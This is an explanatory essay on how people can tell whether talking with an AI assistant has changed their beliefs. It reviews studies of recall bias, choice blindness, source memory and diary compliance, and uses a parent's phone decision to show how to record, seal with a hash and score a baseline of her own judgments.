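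Grady and colleagues asked people to rate their present attitudes before recalling their earlier ones, so the present ratings may have anchored the remembered ones. They accept that this is hard to rule out, but note that most people also said in their own words that their attitudes had not changed. Wolfe and Williams used the same order, but in later work they reversed it for some people and found that the order made no difference.

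### Reconstructing an old opinion

Ross (1989) proposed that people mostly work out their old opinions rather than retrieve them, which would explain most of these findings. On this account, they start from what they think now, which is easy to know, and then apply an implicit theory (an assumption they may never have put into words) about how much that sort of opinion changes over time. Most people assume that their opinions on social questions are fairly stable, so they conclude that they must have thought much the same before. This works if their views really were stable, but if their views have changed, it leads them to miss the change.

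The theory also predicts errors in the other direction, when people expect to have changed. Grady and colleagues cite research by McFarland and Ross (1987) suggesting that people who have just finished a self-improvement programme are more likely to remember their earlier selves as different. If so, someone who thinks an assistant has improved their thinking may remember having been more gullible than they were. Memory could then hide changes in a user's beliefs on subjects where they assume their views are stable, and exaggerate changes where they believe they have learned a lot.

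Wolfe and Williams offer another explanation, that students relied on what came to mind most easily. The students had just read a long text about spanking and had little else to go on, so its arguments influenced what they thought they had believed before. Both explanations may be true. There may also have been little to remember, since some students perhaps first formed an opinion when they filled in the questionnaire. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) describe Converse's (1964) finding that people's answers to some political questions varied almost at random from one survey to the next. Even when someone remembers such an answer perfectly, it is a poor guide to a settled view.

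### What a large replication leaves standing

The early experiments were small, and psychologists have since had trouble reproducing many results of their kind. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants across 39 laboratories in 19 countries, a much larger test of the essay procedure. The underlying theory is that acting against your own attitude is uncomfortable, and that people who feel they acted freely relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude. Some participants wrote arguments for a policy that students generally disliked, usually higher tuition fees. Some of these writers were first reminded that they were free to refuse, while the others were simply told to write. The remaining participants wrote about something neutral.

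Students who received the reminder felt freer to refuse, but it had no effect on their attitudes. On a nine-point scale, those with a choice moved towards the policy by 1.00 point and those without one by 0.97. The 1983 experiment on which the replication was modelled had only ten people in each group and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. The replication's estimate for free choice was 0.02.

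Writing the essay did affect students' answers. Students who wrote on a neutral subject moved by 0.47 points, about half as far as those who argued for the policy, and the difference between the groups was 0.31 standard deviations. This supports one of Williams-Ceci's explanations for the influence of biased autocomplete, that people adjust their attitude to fit what they have written. However, answers also moved over a couple of weeks in the students who had written nothing about the policy.

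Vaidis and colleagues studied attitude change, so their result does not directly contradict Bem and McConnell's finding about memory. It does weaken the theory that such essays persuade their writers because the writers feel free to refuse, and it is a reason for caution about early experiments that used the procedure. But the evidence for recall bias no longer depends on that procedure. Wolfe and Williams changed beliefs with a text, while Grady and colleagues didn't try to change anything, and both found that people remembered their earlier views as closer to their present ones than they really were.

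### When the record itself is wrong

A person who distrusts their memory may turn to a record, but a false record can change what they believe now as well as mislead them about the past. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) studied this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, using choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their recorded answer and then defend the new one. Psychologists first demonstrated choice blindness in 2005 with pairs of photographs. People picked the face they found more attractive, the experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph as if they had chosen it, and many explained why they preferred it.

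Strandberg and colleagues used political opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University in Sweden sat alone with a tablet and read twelve proposals, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. They marked their answer to each on a line from "completely disagree" to "completely agree" and rated how certain they were. The experimenter then came back and went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four marks to the opposite side of the line, so that a supporter of state-run schools appeared to oppose them. People read each proposal aloud and said where their mark was. Half of them also had to explain why they held that view. Everyone could press a button to change an answer that looked wrong.

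Participants did not correct 52 per cent of the false answers, and about a third corrected neither of the two they were shown. They were most likely to catch a swap when their original view had been both extreme and confident.

A few minutes later, they answered the same questions on paper, and 73 per cent of the answers they had failed to correct were on the false side of the line. After a week, 41 per cent still were, while only 12 per cent of the unaltered answers had crossed the middle. A second experiment with 232 people had similar results. After a week, 47 per cent of the answers they had failed to correct were still on the false side, compared with 17 per cent of the unaltered answers.

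Giving reasons made the effect stronger. In the two experiments combined, people who had only acknowledged a false answer were about 10 points from their original position on a 100-point scale a week later, and those who had explained it were about 20 points away. The experimenter didn't supply any arguments, so people had persuaded themselves. Talking for longer made no detectable difference among those who accepted the false answer.

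These figures overstate the effect a little, because people decided for themselves whether to correct an answer, and those who accepted a swap tended to have weaker views, which might have shifted anyway. A fairer comparison is between all the answers the tablet falsified, including the ones people corrected, and the untouched ones, because the software chose at random which answers to falsify. On that basis, the shift after a week was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, which is still considerable for a single false mark that people saw once. However, the participants were mostly young people at one Swedish university, and a week is short compared with the months over which someone might consult a memory summary.

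Strandberg and colleagues don't regard the participants as irrational. People often work out what they think from what they believe they have said before, much as they would judge somebody else's opinions, and a record of their own answers is normally good evidence. But a wrong record of someone's past views can change their present ones. The person's views then match the record, so comparing the two won't reveal the change.

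Suppose the mother had made one tired remark in February and the assistant stored it as "User is relaxed about children having phones". In September she asks what she used to think, reads the note, and tells the assistant why she felt that way. She is doing much the same as the people who had to explain a false answer. Strandberg and colleagues did not test notes written by an AI, and the effect of those notes could be stronger or weaker. Their participants were checking marks they had made minutes earlier, so someone checking a note about last winter may be even less likely to catch an error. But the tablet reversed opinions outright, while assistants' notes more often drop a doubt or make a passing mood look permanent, which may change people's views less. In either case, a baseline is useful only if nothing can alter the stored answers afterwards.

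### Forgetting whose idea it was

People also forget where their ideas came from. Psychologists call memory of an idea's origin "source memory", to distinguish it from memory of the idea itself. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested it on 184 adults in the US and UK, most of whom already used AI tools at least several times a week. They came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen, and said whether they had produced the idea and the wording alone or with AI support.

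People correctly identified the source of an idea 92 per cent of the time when they had done everything themselves, and 79 per cent of the time when both the idea and the sentence had come from the chatbot. They were less accurate when the work was mixed. If the idea was their own and the chatbot had helped with the sentence, they were right 64 per cent of the time. If the idea had come from the chatbot and they had written the sentence, they were right only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. In most of those cases, they took credit for the chatbot's idea.

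The likely reason is that people infer where something came from using what they remember about it, such as the effort of producing it. In the second session, participants saw only the finished sentence. If they had written it themselves, they would remember some effort and conclude that the idea was theirs too. They also overestimated how well they had done, by 12 percentage points for ideas and 6 for wording.

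The researchers chose problems that would not stir strong opinions, so the study doesn't show that people lose track of where their beliefs came from. They also made participants paste in the chatbot's ideas rather than type them, which may have left less to remember than a real discussion would. Still, people often take a point from an assistant and put it in their own words. If the assistant gave the mother the idea that bedtime routines matter more than phones, and she then wrote it into her email to the school, she could easily come to remember it as her own observation.

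This makes belief offloading hard to notice in yourself. A transcript is more useful than memory because it shows whether the user or the assistant mentioned the idea first, though it can't show whether the user had already heard it from, say, her sister.

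## Recording a baseline of one's own judgments

Suppose the mother starts using her assistant in January and records her views on the 11th, when she has asked it only about recipes and the school's rules. If she wrote only "I'm against phones for young children," she could still agree with that statement in September after changing her mind about almost all her reasons. She needs questions narrow enough that her answers would change if her views did. She writes ten without the assistant's help and answers them in one sitting.

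| | Question | Answer on 11 January | Discussed with the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How likely is it that on 1 September the school's published rules will ban phones for the whole school day, breaks included? | 40% | Yes |
| 2 | How likely is it that the local football club will finish this season in the top half of its league? | 30% | Never (control) |
| 3 | How likely is it that more than half of twelve-year-olds given a smartphone would, a year later, sleep at least 20 minutes less on school nights than they would have without one? | 85%, or anywhere from 65 to 95 | Likely |
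| 4 | How likely is it that most researchers who study children's sleep would agree with the statement in question 3? | 50%, or anywhere from 20 to 90. No idea, really. | Likely |
| 5 | How likely is it that Shakespeare wrote most of the plays published under his name? | 85%, or anywhere from 70 to 95 | Never (control) |
| 6 | A thirteen-year-old has been quiet and sad for a month. Should his father read his messages without telling him? (1 = definitely not, 7 = definitely) | 3 | Likely |
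| 7 | A mother reads in an AI assistant's reply, with no source given, that a cough medicine is safe for a twelve-year-old. Should she give it to him without checking the label? (1 to 7, as above) | 2 | Likely |
| 8 | Should parents let a twelve-year-old cycle two miles to school alone, on a road with a cycle lane? (1 to 7, as above) | 3 | Never (control) |
| 9 | How sure am I that my answers to questions 3 and 5 are sound? (0 = a guess, 10 = I can't imagine what would overturn them) How much does each question matter to me? (0 to 10) | Sleep: sure 8, matters 9. Shakespeare: sure 6, matters 2. | Likely (sleep); never (Shakespeare) |
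| 10 | Why did I answer question 3 as I did, and what would change my mind? | "My niece was up past midnight with hers all last year, and two teachers told me the tired ones are the ones with phones. I haven't read any studies. If a study gave phones to some children and not to others and found no difference in sleep, I'd come down to about 50. A newspaper column wouldn't move me." | Likely |

The forecasts about the school and the football club are the only answers here that she can check against events, and she can do so by September. Most questions people care about won't be settled by a known date, and the credences about sleep, researchers and Shakespeare cover questions like these. She may never learn the truth about phones and sleep, but a fall from 85 to 60 would still show that her view had changed.

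The three cases can reveal a change in values. She might keep the same factual beliefs about phones but come to think that a child's privacy matters less, and her credences would not show the change. The cough-medicine case tests her standards of evidence. It does this better than asking herself whether she has high standards, because most people would say yes whenever they were asked.

Confidence and importance can change while a credence stays at 85. After a summer of replies that treat a phone as a matter of trust between parent and child, she might still think phones are just as bad for sleep but care less about it. Her written reasons show why she holds the belief. If she still answers 85 in September, but now because "studies show it" rather than because of her niece, she may have offloaded the belief without any of the numbers changing. Written reasons are harder to compare than numbers,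 though, so it is best if someone else reads them side by side.

She writes the reasons last because explaining an answer may make her more committed to it, which could affect any numbers she writes afterwards. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, explaining false answers made participants more committed to them.

### Wording and scales

A question about bird flu is a good model of precision. In October 2005, researchers asked experts how likely the H5N1 virus was to become an efficient human-to-human transmitter in the next three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, shows that the question also defined "efficient" as able to pass through at least two epidemiological generations of humans. Without that definition, two experts could have given different numbers while expecting the same thing to happen.

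The mother's first version of the sleep question was "Phones damage most children's sleep." By September she might take "damage" to mean something worse than she did in January, and her number would fall even though her belief had not changed. So she replaced "damage" with 20 minutes, "most" with more than half, and "children" with twelve-year-olds. If she had written "an hour" instead of 20 minutes, she might have said 40 per cent instead of 85, so she has to use exactly the same words each time.

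Small changes in wording can also change the kind of uncertainty a question involves. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* distinguishes uncertainty about chance, such as the next number in a bingo game, from uncertainty about one's own knowledge, such as the facts of a crime. People think about the two differently, which can affect how close their answers are to 0 or 100. "Will my son sleep badly if he gets a phone?" sounds like a question about chance, while "Do phones harm sleep?" sounds like one about knowledge.

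Numbers are better than words such as "probably" for recording confidence. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how closely 1,202 people's understanding of stated probabilities matched an official scheme. The match was closer with numbers than with words, and adding words to the numbers did not improve it further. The experiment studied communication between people, but someone rereading her own "probably" nine months later faces a similar problem.

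People often rate the same case differently a week later. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), 288 people rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rated them again about a week later. On average, 49 per cent of the ratings changed, typically by nearly two points on a seven-point scale, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint. Only about 17 per cent of the changes came from people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Ratings that changed in the first week were also more likely to change again in the second, which suggests that people were wavering more than being persuaded.

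A move from 3 to 5 on the question about reading a son's messages would therefore mean little by itself. Someone mainly interested in their values can average their answers to more cases on the same theme, since random movements partly cancel out. *Multicultural Interactions Decrease the Tendency to View Any Act as Unambiguously Wrong*, a study of students on two-week trips abroad, did this with twelve acts such as tax fraud and cheating on a test. Ordinary acts like these are also closer to what people discuss with an assistant than runaway trolleys are.

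### Ranges, round numbers and fifty-fifty

The mother gave a range as well as a number for three of her credences, because a single number can suggest more precision than there is. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked older Americans for the chance that they would develop dementia. The researchers then asked whether the number was exact or rounded, and let those who had rounded give a more exact number or a range. Nearly half of all respondents held a range. The median width was 20 points, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. Quite a few ranges didn't include the person's first number.

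A range can also change when the number in the middle doesn't. If the mother's answer went from "85, or anywhere from 65 to 95" to "85, or anywhere from 82 to 88", she would have become much surer of 85. *Capturing richer information*, a study of survey answers given as ranges, found that people widened their ranges when a question left them less certain. But a wide range can also mean that someone believes several answers are true. She might give one because she doesn't know what phones do, or because she thinks they affect some children and not others. A few words beside the range can show which she means.

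*Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern and Glas, 2025) found that 92 per cent of the German households studied used only multiples of five in their inflation forecasts, and 71 per cent used only multiples of ten. Of those who answered when asked why, 41 per cent said the round numbers were what they really expected, 24 per cent said they wanted to keep things simple, and only 14 per cent mentioned uncertainty. Those 14 per cent were no more uncertain than the others by a measure calculated from their forecasts. A round number is therefore poor evidence of how sure someone is, which is another reason to ask about confidence separately.

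Rounding also limits which changes a baseline can reveal. The shifts measured after a focused conversation or a jointly written text were roughly 8 to 12 points. If the mother rounds to the nearest ten, a real fall of 8 points will show up as a fall of 10 about four times in five and will be missed the rest of the time. If she rounds to the nearest five, it will always show up, as either 5 or 10. Finer rounding adds little, since few people can tell a credence of 83 from one of 84.

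An answer of 50 needs care because it may mean "as likely as not" or "I have no idea". Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, attribute an excess of 50s in some surveys to people who have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and mean "I have no idea". Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found that the excess vanished when people answered on a printed scale instead of supplying their own number. A line marked from 0 to 100 can serve as such a scale and is easy to draw. However, Giustinelli and colleagues did not find that people who first answered 50 were vaguer about dementia than other respondents, so it would be wrong to treat every 50 as a sign of ignorance.

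It is simpler to ask people what they mean by a number. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and say whether each figure was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. The mother does the same when she writes "No idea, really" beside her answer of 50 about what researchers think. If she answers 50 again in September but now regards it as a good estimate, her view has changed in a way the number doesn't show.

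### Scoring the forecasts

For forecasts that come true or don't, a penalty can reward honesty. The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability as a fraction, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast made with complete confidence scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The mother gave a 40 per cent chance that the school would ban phones. If it does, she scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and if it doesn't, she scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16.

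Now suppose that her true credence is q, and she is wondering whether to write down some other number p. By her own lights, the event will happen with probability q, at a penalty of (1 − p)², and fail to happen with probability 1 − q, at a penalty of p². The penalty she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her choice of p affects only the first term on the right, which is never negative and is zero when p equals q, so she expects the lowest penalty if she writes what she really thinks. If her true credence is 0.4, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she writes 0.4, 0.25 if she hedges with 0.5, and 0.33 if she writes 0.1 to look decisive.

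Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome is essential. If the penalty were the distance itself, her expected penalty would be 0.48 for honestly writing 0.4 but only 0.40 for writing 0, so she would have a reason to exaggerate.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) defines a proper scoring rule as one that makes truthful reporting the best choice for the person answering. When the score determines a payment, squared penalties are proper only for people who care about the average payment and not the risk. People who dislike risk do better by shifting their answers towards 50. Economists therefore devised the binarized scoring rule, in which a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize, so in theory attitudes to risk don't matter.

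In practice, people misunderstood these incentives. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, found error rates above 40 per cent when they explained the incentives in full, and only 15 per cent of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers behind the payments. The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), reports that the false answers leaned towards the centre of the scale. A later *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed this, but it reanalysed the same data and so isn't independent evidence. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several such payment schemes with simply asking people online, and according to 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation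 Online?*, the elaborate schemes did not always produce better data.

Nobody is paying the mother, so she can write down what she thinks and calculate her scores after the events. Two forecasts reveal little about her judgment because luck has a large effect on so few outcomes. Judging by accuracy whether a change was an improvement requires many more forecasts. No scoring rule applies to her other eight questions, and answering those honestly benefits her only by making the later comparison more useful.

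*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) also used payments to measure confidence. Participants earned money if their estimate was close enough to the correct value, and they could swap that bet for a gamble with a known chance of winning. Someone who keeps the bet when the gamble would win 70 per cent of the time must be at least 70 per cent sure that the estimate is close enough. This method requires a correct value, which the sleep question doesn't have, so the mother uses a scale from 0 to 10 and describes both ends.

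### Choosing the topics

Some topics should be ones the user has already raised with the assistant, which she can find in a list of past chat titles. She should write the questions without rereading the replies, or she may adopt their framing. Other topics should be ones likely to come up, and upcoming decisions are the best guide to these. The mother expects to think about phones, medicines and her son's moods this year. Someone else might choose a parent's care, a change of job or an election.

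Control questions, on subjects she has never discussed with the assistant, show how much her answers change without such discussion. They work best when they resemble the questions they accompany. Her answer to the Shakespeare control question starts at 85, like her answer to the sleep question, so any drift of extreme answers towards the middle should show up in both. The control ratings in Teng and colleagues' study started too near the middle to show this drift.

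The cycling question helps her check whether her son's age explains a change in her view of phones. He will be older in September, and that alone might make her more relaxed about them. If she has also become more relaxed about letting a twelve-year-old cycle alone, his age is a better explanation than if only her view of phones had changed. The comparison is imperfect because his friends may all get phones without any of them getting a bicycle.

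A control question works only if she doesn't discuss it with the assistant. If *Macbeth* homework leads to a conversation about who wrote Shakespeare's plays, she can no longer use that question as a control, so it is sensible to write a few spares. She can ask other parents, rather than the assistant, about the cycling question.

### Starting late

Many people will think of a baseline only after months of use. If the mother has the idea in September, she should answer the ten questions immediately, before looking at anything she wrote earlier. Old messages could influence her answers, as the altered marks influenced Strandberg and colleagues' participants. Her September answers give her a baseline for later changes, but for the earlier months she has only whatever records she happened to leave.

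The mother's January message to her sister might read, "He's not getting one before 14, they wreck their sleep." This shows that she thought phones were harmful, but she could have been 70% or 99% sure. People also write when they feel strongly, and adapt what they write to the reader. If her sister hates phones, the message may overstate the mother's opinion. An essay has more detail, but essay writers usually defend a position and leave out doubts. She also needs to check that an assistant didn't help write the essay.

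Votes and purchases show what someone did, which is harder to embellish. But ballots are secret, so the evidence of a vote is usually the voter's own memory. That memory may be fairly good, as it was when Grady and colleagues' surveys asked people which candidates they had backed, but a vote combines opinions on dozens of issues. A bank statement is a more exact record. If the mother bought an alarm clock in February so that her son wouldn't need a phone by his bed, she probably took the risk to his sleep seriously at the time, though she may also have bought it because it was half price.

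The greatest danger is that she will choose evidence that fits the story she already believes. She can reduce it by setting a rule first, such as taking every message from December and January that contains the word "phone", and running the search herself instead of asking the assistant. She could then ask a friend who hasn't seen her September answers to read the messages and estimate a range for her credence at the time. If the friend's range is 70 to 100 and her September answer is 60, her view has probably changed, though no one can say exactly how much.

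### Storing the answers

A baseline should be kept where its owner can't easily change it and the assistant can't read it. The simplest method is to write it on paper, seal it in an envelope and sign across the flap. The mother could replace an envelope she keeps at home, so she gives it, or a second copy, to her sister. A file on a memory stick is easier to copy and compare later. The file should not go into an online folder that the assistant can search, because the assistant might bring the old answers into a conversation or use them to guess what she wants to hear.

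A cryptographic hash lets her prove that a file is unaltered without showing anyone what is in it. As NIST's *Hash Functions* explains, a hash algorithm turns a message of any length into a short code of fixed length. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.) A widely used algorithm, SHA-256, produces 64 letters and digits. For "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" the code begins d7a8fbb3, and with a full stop added it begins ef537f25. To use it, the mother takes these steps:

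1. She types her questions and answers into a plain text file called baseline.txt, with the date. At the end she adds a line of 30 or so random characters.
2. She computes the hash on her own computer. On a Mac she types `shasum -a 256 baseline.txt` in the Terminal, and on Windows she types `certutil -hashfile baseline.txt SHA256` at the command prompt. She doesn't ask the assistant to do it, because that would mean showing it the file.
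3. She sends the code to her sister in a text message, which gives it a date, and her sister keeps the message. She saves the file in two places and never edits it.
4. When she opens the file in September, she runs the same command again and her sister compares the two codes.

If the codes match, the file is exactly the one that existed when she sent the message. NIST lists the properties that make this reliable. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code as the first, or even construct two different files whose codes match, so she can't prepare a flattering version in advance. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the text either. Her sister could test guesses, and would need at most 101 if the file contained only a single credence, but the random characters make guessing impractical.

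Older hash algorithms may not be safe for this. NIST told US federal agencies in 2015 to stop using SHA-1 to generate time stamps, but it allows SHA-256 for every use of a hash. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. SHA-256 is probably not one of them. The companies say that NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected, and *HashSLH-DSA / HashML-DSA and choice of hash function* (Kettlewell, 2026) quotes one of those standards as requiring approved hash functions, which include SHA-256. The changes described in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) concern digital signatures and the exchange of secret keys. A paper copy with her sister doesn't depend on any of these algorithms.

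If the codes differ, the file has changed, but the change may be trivial. Adding one space or saving the text in another format produces an entirely different code. The code doesn't contain her answers, so she can't use it to recover the original text, and it is useless if she loses the file.

A matching code also doesn't show that the answers were sincere. She might have written 85 because her sister would approve, or because she was tired and wanted to finish. The code doesn't show that this was her only baseline, either. She could have sent codes for three different files to three different friends and, in September, opened the file that made her look most consistent.

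## Diaries and repeated questions

With a sealed baseline, the mother can compare her September answers with her January ones. But if her credence that phones harm sleep has fallen from 85 to 60, the two answers don't show whether it fell a few points each month, dropped after one long evening with the assistant, or reached 40 in June and has risen since. To find out, she has to answer some of the questions between those dates. Researchers have four main ways of timing such questions, each suited to a different speed of change.

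### When to ask

The most familiar method is a diary with a fixed daily entry. Every night, the mother could write down which subjects she discussed with the assistant, what she took from the conversation and how sure she felt. The diary would show changes over days and weeks and record events and reasons before she forgets them, but it is a poor way to track slow drift in a credence. A fall of two points a month is less than a tenth of a point a day, and if she wrote 85 last night, she will probably write 85 tonight because she remembers it.

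In experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, people answer short questions on their phones at set or random moments, often several times a day. This can catch feelings that come and go within hours, such as a burst of confidence after a flattering reply. But *Understanding health behaviours in context*, a review of 633 such studies, found a median length of only 14 days. To follow slower changes, researchers have to repeat the two weeks of questions months later.

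An event can also trigger an entry. After any long AI session, the mother would note its subject and length and answer the baseline question closest to that subject. This can catch a sudden shift, and a second answer some weeks later shows whether it lasted. She has to define "long" beforehand, or she will record only the sessions that struck her as important. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, asked for entries about key moments instead of daily ones. In one entry, participants named a conversation and completed the sentence "I realized the relationship had changed because I felt". This prompt is useful for learning about turning points, but it assumes that there was one. Entries about long sessions also miss the influence of passing remarks, such as the single sentences about basic income in Velez and colleagues' field experiment.

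The slowest design repeats the whole baseline every few months. It suits gradual drift, because small changes have time to grow larger than the rounding in her answers, and she has time to forget what she wrote. But a shift can come and go between two repeats. In the pilot for the basic-income study, the effect of a one-sided conversation about social media had almost vanished after nine weeks, so quarterly questions might have missed it.

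A study can combine designs. Velez and colleagues, for example, repeated only one basic-income question in their weekly surveys and asked all three only immediately before and after the overt conversation.

### Claimed and actual entries

The best-known evidence on whether people keep diaries honestly comes from a study of patients with chronic pain. *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003) had them record their pain three times a day, at set times, for 21 days. Some patients wrote on paper, in a binder that electronically logged when they used it. They handed in cards for 90 per cent of the set times, give or take 15 minutes, but the log showed that they had made only 11 per cent of the entries on time. They never opened the binder on 32 per cent of days, yet they handed in over 90 per cent of the entries for those days. Patients who used an electronic diary, which stamped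 the time on each entry, made 94 per cent of theirs on time.

The researchers had first published these results in the British Medical Journal in 2002. According to PharmaVoice, an industry magazine, compliance on paper was still only 20 per cent when the researchers allowed a 90-minute window, so slight lateness didn't explain most of the gap. Invivodata, one of the organisations behind the research, supplied electronic diaries for clinical trials and so had an interest in the outcome. The electronic diary also had features designed to keep people on schedule, so the comparison wasn't simply between paper and a screen.

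*Paper or plastic* reports three later studies with more reassuring results. In the first, signals prompted people to write at random times, and the times they recorded matched the signals too closely to have been made up. The other two found that paper and electronic diaries gave equivalent data, with minor exceptions.

Equivalent data may be enough for studying average pain, but studying drift leaves less room for error. If the mother fills in June's missing entries in September, her September opinions will affect what she remembers, and this recall bias will hide the change she is looking for. She should date each entry when she writes it and leave missed ones blank. If she texts her sister "done" after each entry, she will have a record of the date that she can't change later.

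She has less reason to fake entries than a patient who wants to please a researcher, but nobody will notice if she stops writing them. *Using instrumented paper diaries to document self-monitoring patterns in weight loss* (2007), which used similar electronics during an 18-month programme, notes that people's records of their eating get worse over time and that many people, intentionally or not, don't keep them faithfully.

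### How many questions people answer

Experience-sampling software records which prompts people answer, and the response rate is usually high. *Understanding health behaviours in context* found an average of 81 per cent, and Ma, Deng and colleagues, in *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer*, found 79 per cent across 23 studies. But they estimate that the rate in a new study of the same kind could be anywhere from 49 to 93 per cent, so the average doesn't reliably predict the rate in any one study. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* reports only 63 per cent among 626 Europeans, who received between 11 and 12 surveys a day for nine days.

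People seem to answer a larger share of prompts when they are asked less often. *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, a review of studies of adolescents and young adults, found that people completed 91 per cent of once-daily diaries and 77 per cent of surveys sent several times a day. These figures somewhat overstate compliance, because 13 of the 48 studies had dropped some participants, often for answering too little. More prompts can still produce more answers overall. *Compliance and Retention With the Experience Sampling Method*, which covers people with severe mental disorders, estimates that each extra prompt a day lowers compliance by only about one percentage point.

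Duration matters more for drift, but there is less evidence about it. In *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (2023), Howard and Lamb sent 182 surveys to 196 students who drank alcohol. The share of surveys answered fell gradually from 89 to 70 per cent over the 14 weeks. Surprise bonuses didn't help, and students who won a gift card completed fewer surveys the week after. A diary that has to last a year should therefore require very little at a time.

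In the European study, people were also more likely to answer surveys triggered by an event, such as 20 minutes of uninterrupted sitting, than surveys sent at random times. They answered less at weekends than on weekdays, and less in the afternoon and evening than in the morning. The mother is therefore probably most likely to fill in her diary on a weekday morning. The answers she misses may also differ from the ones she gives. If she skips the diary in frantic weeks, and those are when she uses the assistant most, her record will understate her use.

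### When asking changes the answer

Measuring a belief can also change it, which researchers call reactivity. Someone who writes "85" every week may become committed to that number. Someone else may come to doubt a view she had never examined before answering the diary's questions. A question can also create a new opinion, and the first few answers will then vary in a way that looks like drift.

In *Electronic diary assessment of pain-related variables* (2005), 71 patients with chronic jaw pain recorded their pain, mood and beliefs about pain three times a day for about two weeks. Afterwards, 73 per cent said the assessment had affected them. People are poor judges of what influences them, so this figure could be too high or too low, but it is large enough to take seriously.

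O'Leary and Fletcher (2024), in *Thinking about Believing*, tested whether reflection changes beliefs. They asked 155 students to rate from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that scientists should be able to modify human DNA to control physical traits and the risk of disease. Each student then read a short passage arguing against their answer. Half answered questions about how the passage compared with what they believed and how convincing it was, while the rest answered questions about its grammar and composition. Everyone then rated the statement again.

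Students who reflected on their beliefs moved towards the passage's position by 0.82 points, and those who considered its grammar moved by 0.47. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). Both groups clearly moved, although more than half of the students gave the same answer as before. O'Leary and Fletcher suggest that the grammar questions may have made students read the passage several times, and familiar claims tend to feel truer. They had no group that read the passage without reflecting on it, so they can't separate the effect of reflection from that of the argument itself. Students gave their second rating straight away, so the change may not have lasted.

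This evidence doesn't show that reflection alone moves beliefs, but it is a good reason to keep the assistant's arguments out of a diary. If the mother copies out its best point about phones each night and compares it with her own view, she may be adding to its effect on her. A diary can also change how she uses the assistant. If it asks her about sleep at breakfast, she may ask the assistant about sleep at lunch. A control question about Shakespeare may make her curious enough to ask the assistant about him too, and the question would then no longer work as a control.

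Some simple habits reduce these problems:

- **Leave weeks or months between repeats of a question.** She is then less likely to copy a number she remembers.
- **Rotate the questions.** If she answers half of them one month and the other half the next, she still has an entry every month but sees each question half as often.
- **Don't reread old answers before giving new ones.** An old 85 could pull the new answer towards it, or tempt her to show how much she has learned. Each entry should go on a separate sheet that she puts away at once.
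- **Answer before opening the assistant that day.** Otherwise, her answer may be partly a response to something she has just read.

She can also check for reactivity by answering a few questions only in January and September. If her answers to the frequent questions have changed but her answers to similar, rarely asked ones haven't, the diary itself may be the cause.

### Diaries of chatbot users

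Several research teams have used diaries or repeated surveys with people who talk to chatbots. *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, by Fan and Liu, reports a six-week study of 16 adults in China with mild to moderate emotional distress. For four weeks, each participant talked twice a week with Ernie Bot, Baidu's chatbot, about subjects of their choice. After the sessions, they rated their mood from 1 to 10 and wrote about any insights, new perspectives or emotional reactions prompted by its replies.

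The participants increasingly talked like the chatbot. The overlap between their wording and the chatbot's rose from 14.8 to 31.6 per cent, and they referred to its earlier statements more often. Their average score on a questionnaire about finding meaning in difficult experiences rose from 23.8 to 28.4. Their diaries shifted from early doubts about the chatbot's insights to remarks about feeling more hopeful or understanding the causes of their problems.

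Without a comparison group, Fan and Liu can't show that the chatbot caused any of this. People who join a study while distressed often feel better a month later anyway. Writing about their troubles may also have helped. One participant said that just typing out worries each week had forced them to organise their thoughts. A group that kept the same diary without the chatbot would have helped to separate the chatbot's effect from these other explanations.

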